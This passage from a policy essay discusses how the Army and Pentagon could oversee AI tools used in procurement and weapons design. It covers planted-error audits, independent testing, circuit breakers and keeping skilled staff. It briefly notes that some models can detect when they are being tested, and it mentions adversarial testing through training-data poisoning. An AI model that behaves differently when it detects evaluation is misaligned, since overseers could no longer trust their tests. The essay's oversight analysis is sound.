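Repeating evaluations without the tool takes much more staff time. If an unaided evaluation takes a team six weeks and an assisted one takes two, then 20 assisted evaluations take 40 weeks, and repeating one of them unaided adds 15 percent to the total. Two human teams given the same proposal will also disagree with each other, so the Army would have to measure that disagreement before it could attribute any difference between the assisted and unaided results to the tool.

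Finished competitions are probably the best place to start. A second opinion during a live competition would delay the award and give the losing bidder an argument for contesting it. But if the team finds a mistake afterwards, it may be too late to change who won.

Someone outside the purchasing office should probably choose the sample. Roe and Turnipseed suggest an independent auditor for AI in acquisition, possibly inside GAO, who could look for patterns across protests and publish the results.

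### Planting errors

Most of these proposals depend on reviewers catching mistakes, and an agency could measure how often they do by planting some. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice. Roe and Turnipseed recommend exercises with red teams, whose members play the adversary, but neither they nor George Mason University suggests planting mistakes in purchasing.

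Suppose an agency adds 40 false findings to a tool's drafts for old competitions and gives the drafts to evaluators who didn't work on those competitions. They catch 30, or 75 percent. With only 40 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 86 percent. If the same evaluators also find 60 errors that nobody planted, there were probably about 80 of those in total, and they missed about 20.

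That estimate is right only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. An obvious error, such as a reference to a submarine in a drone proposal, would make evaluators seem more careful than they are. The agency should also delete some genuine strengths from the tool's list to measure how often evaluators notice omissions.

The main drawbacks are the staff time required and some resentment. Using old competitions avoids the worst risk, which is that a company loses a contract because someone forgot to remove a planted weakness.

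An agency would have to repeat the exercise when the tool changed. Roe and Turnipseed want every tool suspended unless it passes a full revalidation on a fixed schedule, and they want suppliers to give notice of important changes. FedScoop reported that a Palantir representative called GSA's proposed deadlines of seven or 30 days for such notices "unworkable" for companies that sell software as an online service. The objection is reasonable because online software changes constantly, but a board still needs to know if the model it is using is no longer the one it tested.

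### Testing what the machines design

Armies have far more experience with independent testing than with anything else on this list, but it is expensive. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons.

Testers can find serious faults in a system even if they can't explain how it works. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 news report that software developed under Project Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in snow, while soldiers managed 84 percent. Current software may be much better. Testers could discover the problem with snow without reading the software's parameters, but someone had to think of testing it in snow.

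Toh and Ayoub worry that companies will end up testing their own products. The Pentagon has relied on Scale AI, one of the companies that supply its language models, to develop a framework for testing such models, and some industry leaders want "more mature vendors" to certify their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare this to American regulators letting Boeing oversee parts of its own safety certification before two of its airliners crashed.

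They want the Pentagon to expand its central testing office, which Hegseth has cut. Steckler puts the cut at nearly 74 percent of the staff. That figure is higher than the numbers in Hegseth's order imply and probably includes contractors. Steckler also wants the Pentagon to hire people to attack autonomous systems as an enemy would, by poisoning their training data and fooling their sensors.

Testers need information as well as staff. Toh and Ayoub recommend that the Pentagon use its existing contracting powers to negotiate for the data it needs to audit commercial systems. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues in Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, that agencies should secure contractual rights to learn how a tool applies the evaluation criteria, and to question or override it. According to a separate article on the same blog, the rules for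 buying commercial products make it hard for agencies to find out how a model was trained.

For the Army's drones, the search records might be the most useful thing to negotiate for. An engineer who could see which designs the program rejected, and why, could test a few of the runners-up.

### Keeping some of the work for people

Roe and Turnipseed sort uses of AI by how much freedom the software gets. AI would not be allowed to make or recommend decisions such as whether a company is eligible for a contract. It could recommend strengths and weaknesses in a bid, but a person would have to review the reasoning and approve each one. It could run routine compliance checks under supervision and do formatting almost unattended.

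Having a person approve every purchase takes a lot of staff time. The Defense Logistics Agency's automated programme made about 151,000 small awards in a year. If the agency replaced its fixed rules with a learned model and had someone spend ten minutes approving each award, the approvals would take about 25,000 hours a year, or 14 people working full time. The agency could afford the staff, but after reviewing a few thousand small purchases they would probably start approving everything, so checking a random sample seems a better use of their time.

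It is also hard to tell which uses are safe. George Mason University lists summarising proposals among the lower-risk tasks that agencies could start with, but its own example of a failure is a summarising tool that allegedly omits a bidder's best technical ideas. Burr & Forman is more cautious and would have people identify a proposal's strengths and weaknesses, because language models make plausible errors and produce the answers users want to hear.

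The law already reserves the final choice for a person, but this achieves little if a machine wrote everything that person reads. It would be more useful to also reserve some of the earlier work for people, such as writing the requirement, choosing the tests and doing the first reading of the proposals.

People can do that work only if they stay in practice. Roe and Turnipseed warn that newcomers who never draft a requirement or an evaluation may not learn to recognise a bad one. The Pentagon lost about 8 percent of its civilian staff in 2025, according to Steckler, and lost much of their knowledge as well.

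Roe and Turnipseed also propose a "circuit breaker", which would suspend an AI tool in the middle of a competition if its confidence fell too low, its performance drifted or a protest cited AI-generated content. The staff would then finish by hand, assuming that they still could. (A company that expected to lose might also find it convenient to file such a protest.)

An office could keep its skills by running one competition in ten without AI, giving up about a tenth of the time the tool saves. Staff could run the tool on the same proposals afterwards to provide the repeated evaluations with almost no extra work.

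### If nobody could judge the designs

These proposals are easier to carry out while people can still tell a good drone from a bad one. Several would stop working if people lost that ability, as they eventually do in Christiano's story.

| Proposal | Test it mainly serves | If designs became too complex to judge directly |
|---|---|---|
| Marking each finding with its source | Traceable | Identifies the system responsible, but not whether it was right |
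| Telling bidders about AI | Contestable | Helps only if bidders understand their own designs |
| Repeating evaluations | Contestable | Mostly fails |
| Planting errors | Contestable | Works for flaws that people know how to create |
| Independent testing | Contestable | Works where the test resembles real use |
| Keeping trained staff | Explainable and contestable | Staff can run tests but can't judge designs |
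| Reserving decisions | Explainable | People can still set goals, choose tests and stop a purchase |

Of these proposals, only training staff and reserving some decisions for people would do much to make purchases explainable, and both rely on people doing the work. None of the proposals would make a large model's own reasons visible.

Independent testing would remain the most reliable check. The Army can test a drone in a cold chamber without understanding how it works, provided that people it trusts built the thermometer and chose the temperature. Steckler also recommends anonymous channels for troops to report failing equipment. These would keep working too, because a soldier doesn't need to understand a drone to notice that it keeps crashing.

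Engineers could test inspection software by secretly weakening one joint in a drone and checking whether the software reports it. If it doesn't, the Army knows not to rely on the software. A correct report is weaker evidence that the software is reliable, because the flaws that matter may be ones nobody would think of planting, and some models can already detect when people are testing them.

Plans for a whole war are the hardest to test, because nobody can fight the war just to check them. Officials could use the planning system to make smaller predictions, such as how much fuel a brigade will burn in next month's exercise, and compare them with what happens. Wrong predictions would be a reason not to put much trust in the larger plan, though that plan might still contain serious errors about the enemy even if the smaller predictions were right.

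### Would more checking cost lives?

The most serious objection to heavier review is that it could delay weapons in wartime. For a country fighting to survive, such a delay can be as deadly as fielding a weapon too early. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and Steckler writes that delays of several years led to the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines.

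Companies make a peacetime version of the argument. TechNet, a technology trade group, warned that GSA's draft clause could slow purchases, reduce the number of suppliers and limit the government's access to new AI. TechNet has an interest in making this case because its members would have to do the extra work, but a firm with fifteen employees might still decide that the paperwork wasn't worth it.

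Rushing has caused problems in programmes beyond the B-29 and the M-16, though. The Pentagon fielded Switchblade attack drones fairly quickly, but limited early testing left them unprepared for electronic warfare in Ukraine, where they underperformed. The maker of the THAAD missile-defence system told Congress that years of failed tests came from rushed development and poor quality control. The Pentagon signed that contract in 1992 and fielded the first system in 2008, so rushing may well have lost more time than it saved. Steckler doesn't blame testing for the late armoured vehicles, either.

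Steckler proposes matching the testing to the weapon, with quick field trials for cheap drones and perhaps years of evaluation for an advanced fighter. That seems right, although the hardest cases, such as missile defences, would face the longest delays.

Most proposals for purchasing wouldn't delay an award much. Software can log findings as evaluators work, and an office can plant errors in old competitions before a war starts. Two people could check 150 findings in a day, which is fast enough even for a purchase that goes from bid to award in 72 hours. Only repeated evaluations and thorough physical tests need weeks.

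In a real emergency, the Army could sign the contract first and check afterwards. Toh and Ayoub want any emergency exception to the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons to have a time limit, and a limit would suit purchasing too. If the Army had to finish its checks within 30 days of signing a contract for 2,000 drones, it could still cancel any the factory hadn't built yet.
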